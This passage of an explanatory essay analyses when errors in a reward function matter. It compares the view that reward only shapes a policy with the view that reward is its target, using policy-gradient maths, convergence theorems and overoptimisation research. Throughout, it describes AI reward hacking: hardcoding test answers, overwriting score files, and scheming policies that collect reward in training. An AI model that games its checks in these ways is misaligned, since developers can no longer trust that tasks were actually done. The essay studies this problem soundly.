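# Where errors in a reward function matter: reward as a shaping signal and reward as a target

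## Reward, misspecification and the two accounts of what reward does

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does. The system attempts a task, a program or a person gives the attempt a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to make behaviour like that in high-scoring attempts more common. Developers have used the method to train game-playing programs and robots, and they now use it on large language models that write code and operate software. The rule that assigns the reward is called the *reward function*, and it rarely matches what its designers want in every case. For example, a set of software tests may pass a broken program, and a human judge may prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one.

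Which of these departures matter depends on what reward does to the system. On the *shaping view*, reward changes the system through the adjustments made in training, and the system need not pursue reward itself. A flaw in the reward function then matters when it comes up during training, and the damage depends on what the system learns from it. On the *target view*, a capable trained system acts to get high reward, so it may find and use any flaw within its reach, even one that never came up in training.

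### How reward trains a coding model

The *policy* is the trained system's rule for choosing actions. For a language model, it is a probability distribution over the next fragment of text, given the text so far. The model writes by repeatedly drawing a fragment from this distribution and adding it to the text. An *episode*, or trajectory, is one complete run of the policy on a task, including everything the policy observed and did. In a coding task, this includes the problem statement, any reasoning the model writes, any commands it runs, and the program it submits.

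Code suits reinforcement learning because programmers already write unit tests, which check that a piece of a program returns the right output for a given input. A computer can run these tests in bulk and get the same result every time. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) cites the availability of such tests as the main reason reinforcement learning has recently become popular for code generation, and warns that rewards built on them can be gamed unless their designers add safeguards.

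*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) illustrates how reward changes a model during training. It used hard problems from CodeContests, a DeepMind collection of programming-competition tasks, and converted each problem's test cases into at most ten assertions about a Python function. The reward combined the results of these assertions with a score for the format of the model's reasoning. Training ran for 500 steps by default. At each step, the model samples attempts and the reward function scores them. An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then compares each attempt's reward with the average for other attempts at the same problem. It shifts the model's parameters slightly, along an estimated gradient, to make above-average attempts more probable and below-average attempts less probable.

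Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at one problem and two of them pass every test. The update raises the probability of those two and lowers that of the other six, regardless of how the two passed. An attempt that the policy never made has no score and doesn't affect the update, so it helps to call an episode that training did sample a *visited episode*.

### Given reward, intended reward and the gap between them

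Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the model has access to the file with the ten tests. It could write a general program, or it could write ten lines that each check for one test's input and return the answer copied from the test file. The second program passes all ten tests but is useless for any other list.

Programmers call this hardcoding. Anthropic (2025) discusses it under "reward hacking" in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic pairs hardcoding with "special-casing", or writing overly narrow solutions instead of general ones, in a passage that Taucher (2025) copied into a forum for users of the Lean proof language.

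The *given reward* of an episode is the score that the reward function assigns to it. The *intended reward* is the score that the designers would want it to get. The *reward error* is the difference:

reward error = given reward − intended reward

With a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, the median task can produce errors in both directions.

| Episode | Given reward | Intended reward | Reward error |
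|---|---|---|---|
| General program, correct tests | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hardcoded outputs, correct tests | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| General program, one test with a wrong expected value | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The hardcoded program is an *exploit*, behaviour that gets high given reward and low intended reward. The faulty test in the last row is a mistake by the person who wrote it, but it allows another exploit, because a model can turn the 0 into a 1 by adding a special case for that input. *Reward misspecification* means that the reward function has errors on at least some possible episodes. A reward function can therefore be badly misspecified on many episodes that training never samples.

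Much of the literature calls the given reward the proxy reward and the intended reward the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is "unhackable" if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. The paper shows that leaving terms out of the reward function or ignoring fine distinctions between outcomes usually fails to produce an unhackable proxy. The definition concerns averages over everything a policy does, whereas a reward error belongs to a single episode, so a policy can collect a few positive errors and still be getting better at the task.

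Intended reward is hard to measure because designers can't write it down in full. If they could, they would train on it. Experimenters avoid this problem by building tasks where the answer is known in advance. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models whose training rewarded misbehaviour, uses a benchmark called ImpossibleBench. Its makers took existing coding problems and altered the tests to contradict the instructions. Any submission that passes these tests has hacked or special-cased them, so the pass rate directly measures how often a model exploits the tests.

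### The shaping view

The standard statement of the shaping view is *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner. Turner objects to reading a reward function as a description of what the trained system will want. He treats reward as an event that triggers an adjustment, and he proposes calling it a "cognition-updater" because the word "reward" suggests pleasure. In wording he adopted after a correction in November 2022, reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, and so "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent".

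In the median task, then, a model that got full marks by hardcoding answers becomes more likely to look for a test file and copy from it. This bad habit could spread to other tasks, but the model can have it without representing its reward, let alone valuing it.

Turner also states the rival hypothesis precisely. He defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. The definition depends on the agent's choices, so an agent could meet it without explicitly representing reward. The more common term is *reward-seeker*, which means a policy that chooses actions because it expects reward for them and that would make the same choice.

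Turner supports his doubt that training produces such agents with an imagined robot. Whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin, a person presses a button that triggers the update. The network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so the update strengthens computations about them. Later the robot learns what the button does. Turner sees no reason why it should seize the button, since no past update strengthened a decision made in order to get the button pressed. If the robot has come to care about tidying, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the robot out of tidying.

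In a note added in September 2023, Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods and named PPO and REINFORCE. These methods directly adjust the policy's parameters towards actions that scored well, without using a model of the environment to plan ahead. GRPO is also a model-free policy-gradient method.

Other algorithms behave differently in theory. Value iteration keeps a table that estimates the future reward from every situation, and it updates each estimate using those of the situations that can follow, until the estimates stop changing. If the conditions of its convergence theorems hold, it produces an optimal policy, so the agent will cross the world to collect an enormous reward on the other side (Turner's example is cocaine). Turner replies that no real agent explores as the theorems require, because one that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself.

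Turner said in 2022 that he had not analysed what changes when training begins from a pretrained language model, and this gap in the essay matters for the coding model. A pretrained model has already been trained on a good deal of text about rewards and AI systems before its first episode. Partly for this reason, Turner has since raised his estimate of how likely reward-seeking is.

Earlier in 2022 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, had made a looser point in the same direction in an AXRP podcast interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022). He observed that people have bred dogs for a long time, and that in some abstract sense this breeding favours a dog that takes over the world, yet dogs have not developed motivations of that kind. Ngo thought one might hope for the same with AI systems, even ones significantly more intelligent than humans, so that the extreme optima of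 the reward function would be "just not that relevant or salient". This hope concerns how far training pushes a system, and Ngo also complained that many machine-learning researchers take optimisation pressure too lightly. He expected real systems to fall somewhere between a system guided purely by a reward function and a policy that makes no reference to it.

### The target view, and a weaker claim that resembles it

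The target view concerns what a capable trained policy pursues. For the median task, this view implies that the model copied the ten outputs because it expected this to score well, and would have done something else if the grader had checked for something else.

Training selects for high reward, since the algorithm by construction makes above-average attempts more probable. People often cite this to support the target view, but the view does not follow from it. Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim at it. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, if a coding model's reward always comes with a clean test report, training selects equally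 for pursuing clean test reports.

So the target view needs support of its own. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal and needs no superfluous reasoning about means and ends. Daniel Filan made a different argument when he interviewed Ngo. If an outside observer can imagine a trick that an optimal system would use, a system at least as clever as the observer can imagine it too, and training will favour the trick if it raises the score. Ngo answered that the open question is whether the system will want to use the trick, and that a messy process of many small updates determines what it wants. His answer is fair, but it gives no assurance about what the system will end up wanting.

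*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations an AI might have. It gives the example of a coding agent rewarded for the number of test cases it passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates outputs. A pure reward-seeker would earn the maximum reward. A schemer, which collects reward in training to gain influence later for some long-term end, would earn the same, as would a "kludge" of narrower drives, such as passing every test (including faulty ones) and getting a high score from the reward model. A policy that cared only about passing the correct tests would earn less. The paper uses "motivation" to predict behaviour and makes no claim about desires inside the network.

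### Why hardcoded tests do not decide the matter

Language models now game their tests often enough that people ask Turner whether reward is the target after all. He answers in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that "reward hacking" has covered two different behaviours since Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016. In *reward optimisation*, the system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the reward function to always return the largest possible number, or by searching for an input that the reward model rates absurdly high. In *specification gaming*, the system finds an unintended way to score well on the task, whatever its motive. Hardcoded tests are his standard example, and he judges that nearly all reward hacking observed so far is specification gaming.

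We can't identify a model's motive from its behaviour in training, because the reward-seeker, the schemer and the kludge all hardcode when doing so increases reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on that model, criticises how seldom people separate the behaviour from the reasons behind it. The model's written reasoning is only slightly better evidence. If a model writes that it is doing something "to get higher reward", it may be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, repeating a pattern from texts about AI, treating reward as a means to some other end, or valuing reward for its own sake.

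A more informative experiment would separate reward from what usually accompanies it. Developers could credibly tell the model that, for one episode, full reward goes to a median program that fails the visible tests. A reward-seeker would fail the tests on purpose, while a policy that habitually copies expected outputs, or that is driven to see tests pass, would have no reason to.

Turner's distinction between the two behaviours is also less clear than it looks. One commenter on the later essay recalled a model that was supposed to make a function run faster but instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zeros. Another replied that this would be specification gaming, because the timer is an input to the reward function, like a camera. That reading seems better, but a different engineer might count the timer as part of the reward function.

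Another comment describes a middle case that matters more for reward errors. The commenter thinks that models such as OpenAI's o3 "want" to solve the task, where "the task" is closer to what the grader checks than to what the user meant, and that they will try new ways of solving it that training never rewarded. Such a model might not be pursuing the reward number, so it would not meet Turner's definition of a reward optimizer, but it could still search for a flaw in the tests that it never encountered in training. An error that training never reached can therefore become dangerous even when the model is not a reward optimizer by Turner's definition.

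Suppose the test file in the median task was unreadable throughout training and becomes readable only afterwards. The reward function always contained the hardcoding exploit, with its error of +1, but no update ever reflected that error. If reward only shaped the policy, the error had no effect on the policy. But if the policy seeks reward, or something close to it, it has a reason to open the file at the first opportunity. The two accounts therefore disagree about on which episodes a reward error does harm.

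## Errors on episodes the policy visits and on those it does not

The shaping view's claim about which reward errors do harm follows from the arithmetic of the training update. Write τ for an episode and π(τ) for the probability that the policy produces it. Write G(τ) for the given reward, I(τ) for the intended reward and e(τ) for the reward error, so that G = I + e. The average given reward is

J = Σ π(τ) G(τ),

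where the sum runs over all possible episodes. A policy-gradient method moves the parameters in the direction that raises J fastest, which is the gradient ∇J. Only π depends on the parameters, and ∇π equals π ∇log π, so

∇J = Σ π(τ) I(τ) ∇log π(τ) + Σ π(τ) e(τ) ∇log π(τ).

The first sum is the update the designers would want, and the second is what misspecification adds to it. Each term of the second sum multiplies an episode's probability by the error in its reward and by ∇log π(τ), the direction in parameter space that makes the episode more likely. An episode with probability zero therefore adds nothing to the update, however large the error in its reward.

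An algorithm can't run every possible episode of a coding task, so it samples some and averages G(τ) ∇log π(τ) over the sample. The factor π(τ) disappears from the formula because likely episodes are sampled more often. An episode that isn't sampled has no term in the average, so any error in its reward contributes nothing to that update.

An error that is the same for every episode also does no harm on average. If e(τ) is always c, the second sum becomes c times the gradient of Σ π(τ), which is zero because probabilities sum to one. In a single batch the constant still adds some random noise, though GRPO removes this by subtracting the group's average reward. The effect of an episode's error therefore depends on how far it departs from the policy's average error. A bonus of 1 for every step the model takes varies across episodes and favours long ones.

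Whichever errors enter an update, the update can also change the probability of unsampled episodes, partly because the probabilities of all episodes must sum to one and partly because a neural network computes them with the same parameters.

### A rare exploit in numbers

Suppose a coding model has three options. Option A is a correct program, with a given reward of 1. Option B is a broken program, with a given reward of 0. Option C writes a 10 into the file where the tests record the score, so its given reward is 10, although its intended reward is 0. The model chooses A and B about half the time each and C once in a million attempts.

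A *softmax* policy assigns each action a number called a logit and makes the action's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives the gradient for a task like this one, where the policy makes a single choice and then gets its reward. The gradient on an action's logit is the action's probability times the difference between its reward and the policy's average reward, which is about 0.5 here.

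| Option | Probability | Given reward | Gradient on its logit | Gradient if the reward were as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct program | about 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| B, broken program | about 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| C, overwritten score | 0.000001 | 10 | +0.0000095 | −0.0000005 |

The error reverses the sign of C's gradient, but the push towards C is about 26,000 times weaker than the push towards A, even though C's reward is ten times as large.

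These are averages over all possible samples, but a real run either samples C or doesn't. The coding study described earlier trained for 500 steps by default, which at 200 attempts per step would be 100,000 attempts. If C's probability stayed at one in a million, the chance of never sampling C would be about 0.90 in a run of that size and about 0.00005 in a run of 10 million attempts. So the same flaw in the reward function would probably be harmless in the small run and would almost certainly show up in the large one.

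As the model learns to prefer A, however, the probabilities of C and the other alternative fall. With exact gradient updates and a learning rate of 1 (the learning rate sets the size of each step), A reaches a probability of about 0.999 after 500 updates, and C falls to about 6 in 100 million. Learning the intended task has made the model less likely to find the exploit, although the reward function still rewards it ten times as much.

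A single visit to C can undo this. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) analyses the sampled form of the update. The chosen action's logit rises by the learning rate times its reward times one minus its probability, and every other logit falls by the learning rate times that reward times the other action's own probability. If the model samples C at the start, C's logit therefore gains 15 times the learning rate on the logits of A and B. At a learning rate of 0.1, this makes C about 4.5 times as likely, which is still very rare. At a learning rate of 1, C's probability jumps from one in a million to about 0.77. Averaging over a batch of 200 attempts would divide the logit shift by 200. Whether one visit matters thus depends on the learning rate and batch size, which are not part of the reward function.

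### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The example seems to conflict with well-known theorems that policy-gradient methods converge to the best policy. "Best" here means best by the given reward, which is C among the three options, so the theorems appear to imply that training will find the exploit.

In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), Agarwal and colleagues proved that the expected reward of a *tabular* softmax policy, which keeps a separate logit for every action in every situation, converges to the highest possible value as the number of updates goes to infinity. The proof requires the exact gradient, a small enough learning rate, and a positive probability of starting training in every possible situation.

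That last condition matters for reward errors. Mei and colleagues show what can happen without it, using a set of separate choice problems in which the policy never leaves the problem it starts in. If training never starts in one of the problems, the gradient on that problem's logits is exactly zero, and the policy there can stay as bad as it was at the beginning. The median task has this form when its test file becomes readable only after training. The probability of the file being readable was zero throughout training, so the theorem does not apply, however much the policy trains on other situations.

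Even when the condition holds, the guaranteed result can take a very long time to arrive. The same paper proves an upper bound on the shortfall from the best reward after t updates. The bound is proportional to 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action has at any point. If the best action is an exploit with a tiny probability, c is also tiny and the bound is nearly useless. In a rough calculation from the exact gradient for the three options, C's probability falls as low as about 2 in 10 billion, and C overtakes A only after about 500 million updates at a learning rate of 1.

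Small differences in the initial policy can also have large effects. Mei and colleagues ran exact updates on three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the policy first moved towards the action worth 0.9 and needed more than 7,000 updates to leave it.

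Both delays come from a low initial probability for the best action, but learning can also be slow when all actions start with equal probability, as Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*. They build a chain of situations with at most three actions in each, start training in every situation equally often and supply exact gradients. Coming within 0.07 of the best average value still takes at least as many updates as the number of situations raised to a power that grows exponentially with how far ahead the rewards lie. This is because the policy learns the later links of the chain only after the earlier ones, and each link takes at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time taken by the link two places before it. If one link took 1,000 updates, the link two places on would take about 32,000, and the link two places after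 that over 5 million.

Li and colleagues constructed this example as a worst case, and most tasks will be easier. But an exploit that needs many steps in the right order, with all the reward at the end, has the same delayed payoff. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, presents this lower bound alongside Agarwal and colleagues' theorem and gives the intuition for both, which is that the method still reaches the optimal policy but progresses very slowly whenever the best action's probability is close to zero.

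Real training estimates gradients from samples, and the choice of algorithm then affects which action the policy settles on. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compares ordinary softmax policy gradient with two faster variants, including natural policy gradient, the prototype for PPO. Both variants converge exponentially fast with exact gradients, but with samples each has a positive probability of settling permanently on any action, including the worst. The ordinary method still converges to the best action in probability when it uses samples.

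The three-option example shows the cause. The sampled natural gradient divides the reward by the action's probability. Each time the model samples A, A's logit rises by at least the learning rate, so the alternatives soon become too rare to sample and the policy may never try C. If it does try C at the start, C's logit rises by 10 million times the learning rate. Chance in the early samples therefore determines whether the exploit's probability falls toward zero or rises toward one. The analysis assumes noiseless rewards, and PPO limits how far an update can move the policy, so the result doesn't directly apply to PPO.

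Ordinary softmax policy gradient avoids this trap because its steps shrink as the policy becomes more certain. Mei, Zhong and colleagues show that an action's probability can't fall faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so the policy samples every action infinitely often with probability 1. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the convergence guarantee to any constant learning rate, provided no two actions have the same average reward. In a single-choice task, the policy will therefore eventually sample even a rare exploit.

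Even if a policy would eventually learn to exploit an error in the reward, this can take longer than any practical training run. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) bounds the *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always taking the best action. The bound grows logarithmically with the length of the run, but it requires a learning rate no larger than roughly the square of the gap in reward between the best and second-best actions. Lattimore also cites his own lower bound for a continuous-time version of the algorithm, in a case where the best action gives a reward of 1, the second gives slightly less and the rest give 0. If the learning rate is too large a multiple of the squared gap, the regret grows in proportion to the length of the run, even for long runs. A policy could therefore take a very long time to learn an exploit that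 earns only slightly more reward than doing the task as intended. The upper bound also assumes that all actions start out equally likely, and an exploit that starts with a probability of one in a million could take longer to learn.

None of these guarantees covers a language model, whose actions share billions of parameters. They can fail even when actions share parameters in a much simpler way. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) proves that when a policy computes its logits from a short list of features, softmax policy gradient can fail to reach the best action even if those features fit the rewards perfectly. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) describes the failure as a plateau from which no uphill path leads to the best policy. Whether the policy escapes depends on whether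 the features can preserve the order of the rewards, and therefore on the network as well as the reward function.

The sampled results guarantee that a rare exploit turns up if training lasts long enough, so the theorems don't support ignoring flaws on episodes the policy hasn't visited. They also don't show that training will find every flaw in the reward function. The practical question is how an exploit's probability changes during a run of realistic length.

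### The visited set moves

The calculation for C treated the exploit as a single action, but many exploits take several steps, and training may reward the early steps for good reasons. If the model opens the test file in one of every 1,000 attempts at the median task, then copies the expected answers in one of every 1,000 of those cases, the whole exploit has a probability of one in a million, the same as C's.

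Now suppose that opening the file also helps the model write correct programs, because the tests show what format the output should have. Training rewards those attempts, and the model comes to open the file half the time. If it still copies as rarely as before once the file is open, the probability of the exploit rises 500-fold, to 1 in 2,000. All the rewards that contributed to this rise were correct, and the policy may never have visited the exploit.

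A reward function may also contain many exploits that are each rare. If there are 1,000 of them, each occurs in one attempt in a million, and no two occur together, the policy hits an exploit in about 1 attempt in 1,000. A run of 100,000 attempts would include about 100 exploits on average, so the policy would visit episodes where the reward is wrong, even though any particular exploit would probably not appear.

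Developers often deliberately widen the set of episodes the policy visits. One common method is an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. The bonus for an action is the negative logarithm of its probability, multiplied by a coefficient called the temperature, so rarer actions get larger bonuses. With a temperature of 1, option C would receive a bonus of about 13.8, more than its reward of 10. When there are few enough actions to list, the algorithm can compute this bonus for all of them without trying any, so C becomes more likely before the policy first tries it.

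Mei and colleagues prove that such a bonus keeps every action's probability above a fixed positive level and greatly speeds up convergence, though the final policy remains slightly random. They also warn that the bonus is a poor way to explore, since it takes no account of what the learner doesn't yet know. The bonus therefore makes it easier to reach both good solutions and exploits of reward errors.

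Longer runs and more varied tasks also widen the set of visited episodes. Designers can identify these episodes only after they happen. Before training, designers can sample from the initial policy, but the later policies, which will produce most of the episodes, don't exist yet.

### Algorithms that use more than the current policy's episodes

The errors discussed so far take effect only through episodes that the current policy ran. Value iteration takes the whole reward function as input, so an error can affect it even in situations the agent has never visited. In Turner's example of the distant drug, each pass through the table carries the drug's value one step further back, until it reaches the agent's present situation. If the reward is 1,000, the drug is 100 steps away and each step discounts the future by 1 per cent, the drug adds about 366 to the value of that situation, and the agent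 sets off for the drug.

If the 1,000 is a mistake in the reward function, it has changed the agent's behaviour even though no one ran an episode that reached the drug. Turner is right that nobody can fill in such a table for the real world. But practical algorithms use parts of the idea, and each can be affected by errors that the current policy never encountered.

Some systems plan by using a model of the environment to simulate several courses of action, scoring each with the reward function or a network trained to predict reward, and carrying out the one with the highest score. An error on a simulated episode can therefore determine what such a system does on its first real attempt. Picking the highest score also favours plans whose scores are too high, an effect known as the optimiser's curse.

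Other systems train a second network, the *value function*, to predict how much reward will follow a given situation. Many algorithms use its prediction in place of rewards that an episode hasn't collected yet. If the value function has learned from a few hardcoded programs that an open test file leads to high scores, it may predict high scores wherever a test file is open, including on problems where the model has never hardcoded anything. Errors on visited episodes can therefore spread to episodes the policy hasn't visited.

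Some algorithms save computing power by storing old episodes and training on them repeatedly, a technique called replay. A policy that no longer hardcodes can then keep learning from hardcoded programs that an earlier version wrote, along with their incorrect rewards. Fixing the reward function corrects those rewards only if the developers also rescore the stored episodes.

The GRPO run described earlier does none of this, so the claim that unvisited errors contribute nothing holds quite exactly for each of its updates. For systems that plan or learn a value function, the relevant episodes include any that the planner can simulate or that the value function treats as similar to one it was trained on.

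### Care over realised episodes or correctness on all possible ones

An exchange under a later essay by Turner, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, concerned how much designers should worry about errors on episodes the policy does not visit. In the essay, Turner argues against a common plan for making AI safe, which is to write an objective that captures what people want, train a system on it, and get the system to care about nothing else. The plan requires what he calls *robust grading*, meaning an evaluator that stays correct even on inputs chosen to fool it. He thinks robust grading is unnecessary and seems harder than the entire alignment problem.

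The argument relies on the same fact as the derivation above. Turner quotes Ngo, who wrote that an objective function is a powerful tool because "samples drawn from it shape that agent's motivations and cognition". Ngo was less concerned about the objective's extreme optima because the objective does not define those motivations.

A commenter suggested that it is easy to dismiss the search for a better reward function until one has to specify how to train an actual system. Turner's own example of a training story, about an AI that comes to value diamonds, seemed to the commenter to rely on a reward function that keeps working in new situations.

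The commenter then distinguished two kinds of input missing from the training data. Some have no reason to occur, such as a sequence of flashing lights and clicks that brainwashes a person into enjoying kicking puppies. Others are ordinary, such as a series of videos that teaches knitting. Training constantly produces inputs of the ordinary kind, and a capable AI could predict many of them. The reward function has to stay correct on these. For example, if the AI hides a diamond from the evaluation system, the reward should still depend on the diamond.

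Turner asked which difficult situations would need correct rewards. The commenter gave mundane examples: consistent misclassification, software that freezes for a few minutes, and some cubic zirconia accidentally mixed in with the diamonds. When many similar concepts lie close together, small errors like these could gradually shift what the AI values from one concept to another. The commenter described the result as values with more "unintended optima".

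Turner objected to that phrase, arguing that it does not matter whether an episode is an optimum of the reward function, because only the rewards on episodes that actually happen affect training. He was willing to suppose that designers must reward every such episode very carefully until the AI is smart enough to steer its own training, but he argued that this is far less demanding than guaranteeing correct rewards on all counterfactual episodes.

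For a method like GRPO, the derivation supports Turner. Designers don't need a correct reward for the flashing lights if no policy will ever produce them during training, so they can ignore an enormous number of cases. However, the commenter's ordinary but absent inputs enter the visited set as the policy changes, and designers have to grade them correctly without knowing in advance what they will be. Turner's supposition also holds only until an AI can steer its own training, because the AI can then influence which episodes happen.

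The median task shows how hard careful grading could be even before then. Suppose the designers inspect 100,000 attempts by the initial model. They will find about 100 in which the model opened the test file and probably none in which it copied the answers, so they may well conclude that the reward function is sound. Once the model opens the file half the time, with 200 attempts per training step, a copied solution will appear about once every ten steps and receive full marks.

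## Worst-case errors and the policy that maximises reward

A policy that chooses actions for their reward can look for reward errors instead of having to run into them in training. In the earlier three-option example, a policy that knows all three rewards and picks the highest will overwrite the score file on its first attempt, for a reward of 10.

The argument that a reward-maximising policy goes wrong assumes that the policy ranks its options by the given reward it expects, that it searches widely, and that some option within its reach has a large positive error. An option can rank first because its intended reward is high or because its error is large. The chosen option therefore tends to have an unusually large error, sometimes along with high intended reward and sometimes instead of it.

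Each premise can fail. A policy that compares only two honest programs will rarely find an error worth exploiting, and one that doesn't know the score file is writable can't plan to write to it. Negative errors also do less damage than positive ones. If the tests wrongly fail a good program, the policy submits something else, which does harm only if the replacement is an exploit. The argument also assumes that training has produced a policy that ranks options by reward. Whether it does is a separate question.

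### The optimiser's curse in numbers

Suppose a policy compares n programs that are all equally good, and the grader's errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The grader is right on average, but the policy picks the program with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error. The middle column below gives the expected largest error. The right-hand column gives the same quantity when each error instead exceeds x with probability 1/x², for every x above 1.

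| Programs compared | Expected largest error, normal | Expected largest error, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1,770 |

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Searching 100,000 times more widely roughly triples the largest error if errors are normally distributed, but can multiply it by about 300 if they are heavy-tailed.

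The curse does not by itself make wide search harmful. Suppose the programs' true quality also varies, with a standard deviation of 1 and independently of the normal errors. The highest-scoring of 1,000 programs then scores about 4.6, half from quality and half from error. Its quality of 2.3 is below the 3.2 of the best program available, but far better than a random pick. Even if the errors are three times as large, the winner still has a quality of about 1.0, with an error of about 9.2.

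In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) analyse the options whose score exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently light tail, and if quality has no upper bound, the expected quality of the selected options also rises without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and the tail of quality is sufficiently lighter, expected quality falls back to the average of the whole population, because an extreme score is then almost always due to an extreme error and provides almost no information about quality.

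Light tails alone don't guarantee a good result. In one of the paper's examples, quality is normally distributed, and the grader makes normally distributed errors on middling options (quality between −1 and 1) and none on the others. The grader is then unbiased at every level of quality. Yet very high scores come almost entirely from middling options with large positive errors, because options good enough to earn those scores without error are much rarer. The paper gives the limit of expected quality as 0, while a direct calculation gives 1, but in either case selecting for higher scores eventually stops improving quality.

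### Staying close to the original model

Developers who train language models on human preferences commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is proportional to the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P(x) is the trained policy's probability of producing output x and Q(x) is the starting model's. The reward model's errors should be small on outputs like those it learned from, so a policy that stays near them should be safer.

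With heavy-tailed errors, however, a policy can gain a lot of reward from enormous errors while diverging very little from the starting model. Under the 1/x² distribution from the table, the starting model produces an output with an error above 1,000 once in a million attempts. If the trained policy does so once in a hundred, its average reward rises by about 20, for a divergence of about 0.08 (in natural-log units). The starting model produces an error above a million once in a trillion attempts. If the trained policy does so once in 100,000, its average reward again rises by about 20, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. Errors further out along the tail can give the same gain with even less divergence.

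If the tail is exponential, so that the error exceeds x with probability e^(−x), a policy can't gain a large average reward with little divergence. Producing errors above 1,000 once in a hundred attempts adds about 10 to the average reward and about 10 to the divergence. Producing larger errors proportionally less often leaves both figures about the same.

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution of reward with a finite mean, some policy gets an arbitrarily high average reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the starting model. The proof applies to language models because they generate text one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. The high-reward policy behaves like the starting model nearly all the time, so if usefulness is light-tailed, the policy is no more useful on average. But when error and usefulness are independent and light-tailed,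 and usefulness is unbounded, the usefulness of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty on divergence weakens.

The theorem shows that some bad policies score well, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow during training, which might let usefulness grow too. They also note that a bounded reward prevents this failure.

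The median task has a bounded reward, but maximising it can still favour hardcoding. The general program and the hardcoded one both score 1, so a small difference in reliability can determine which has the higher expected reward. If the model gets a general program right 90 per cent of the time and copies the outputs correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, the policy that maximises expected reward will copy the outputs. Turner similarly argues that when a grader has a maximum score, some good plans will get full marks, but many bad ones probably will too.

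### Over-optimisation measured

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known measurement of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To avoid the cost of human judges, they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. They did this with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the smaller reward model scores highest. As optimisation increased, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

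The fitted curves for the judge's score are d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. α describes how fast the score improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The best-of-n score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Over-optimisation had less effect with larger reward models. Because the judge was itself a model, the experiment measures how far one network departs from another, and only indirectly how far it departs from what people want.

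Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found little sign of the heavy tails that would explain this decline. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify, but still compatible with a light tail. An automated search found some high-scoring strings, but the chat model was very unlikely to write them. Making it produce the best one 1 per cent of the time would have required a divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

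They conclude that error and usefulness probably depend on each other. Optimising for a high error may bring out features in a text that people dislike, so quality falls as the error rises. This seems plausible, and it matches the example of the grader that is erratic only on middling options, but they didn't test it. They also searched only a tiny part of the possible strings, so they can't rule out a heavier tail further out.

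### What theorems say about imperfect proxies

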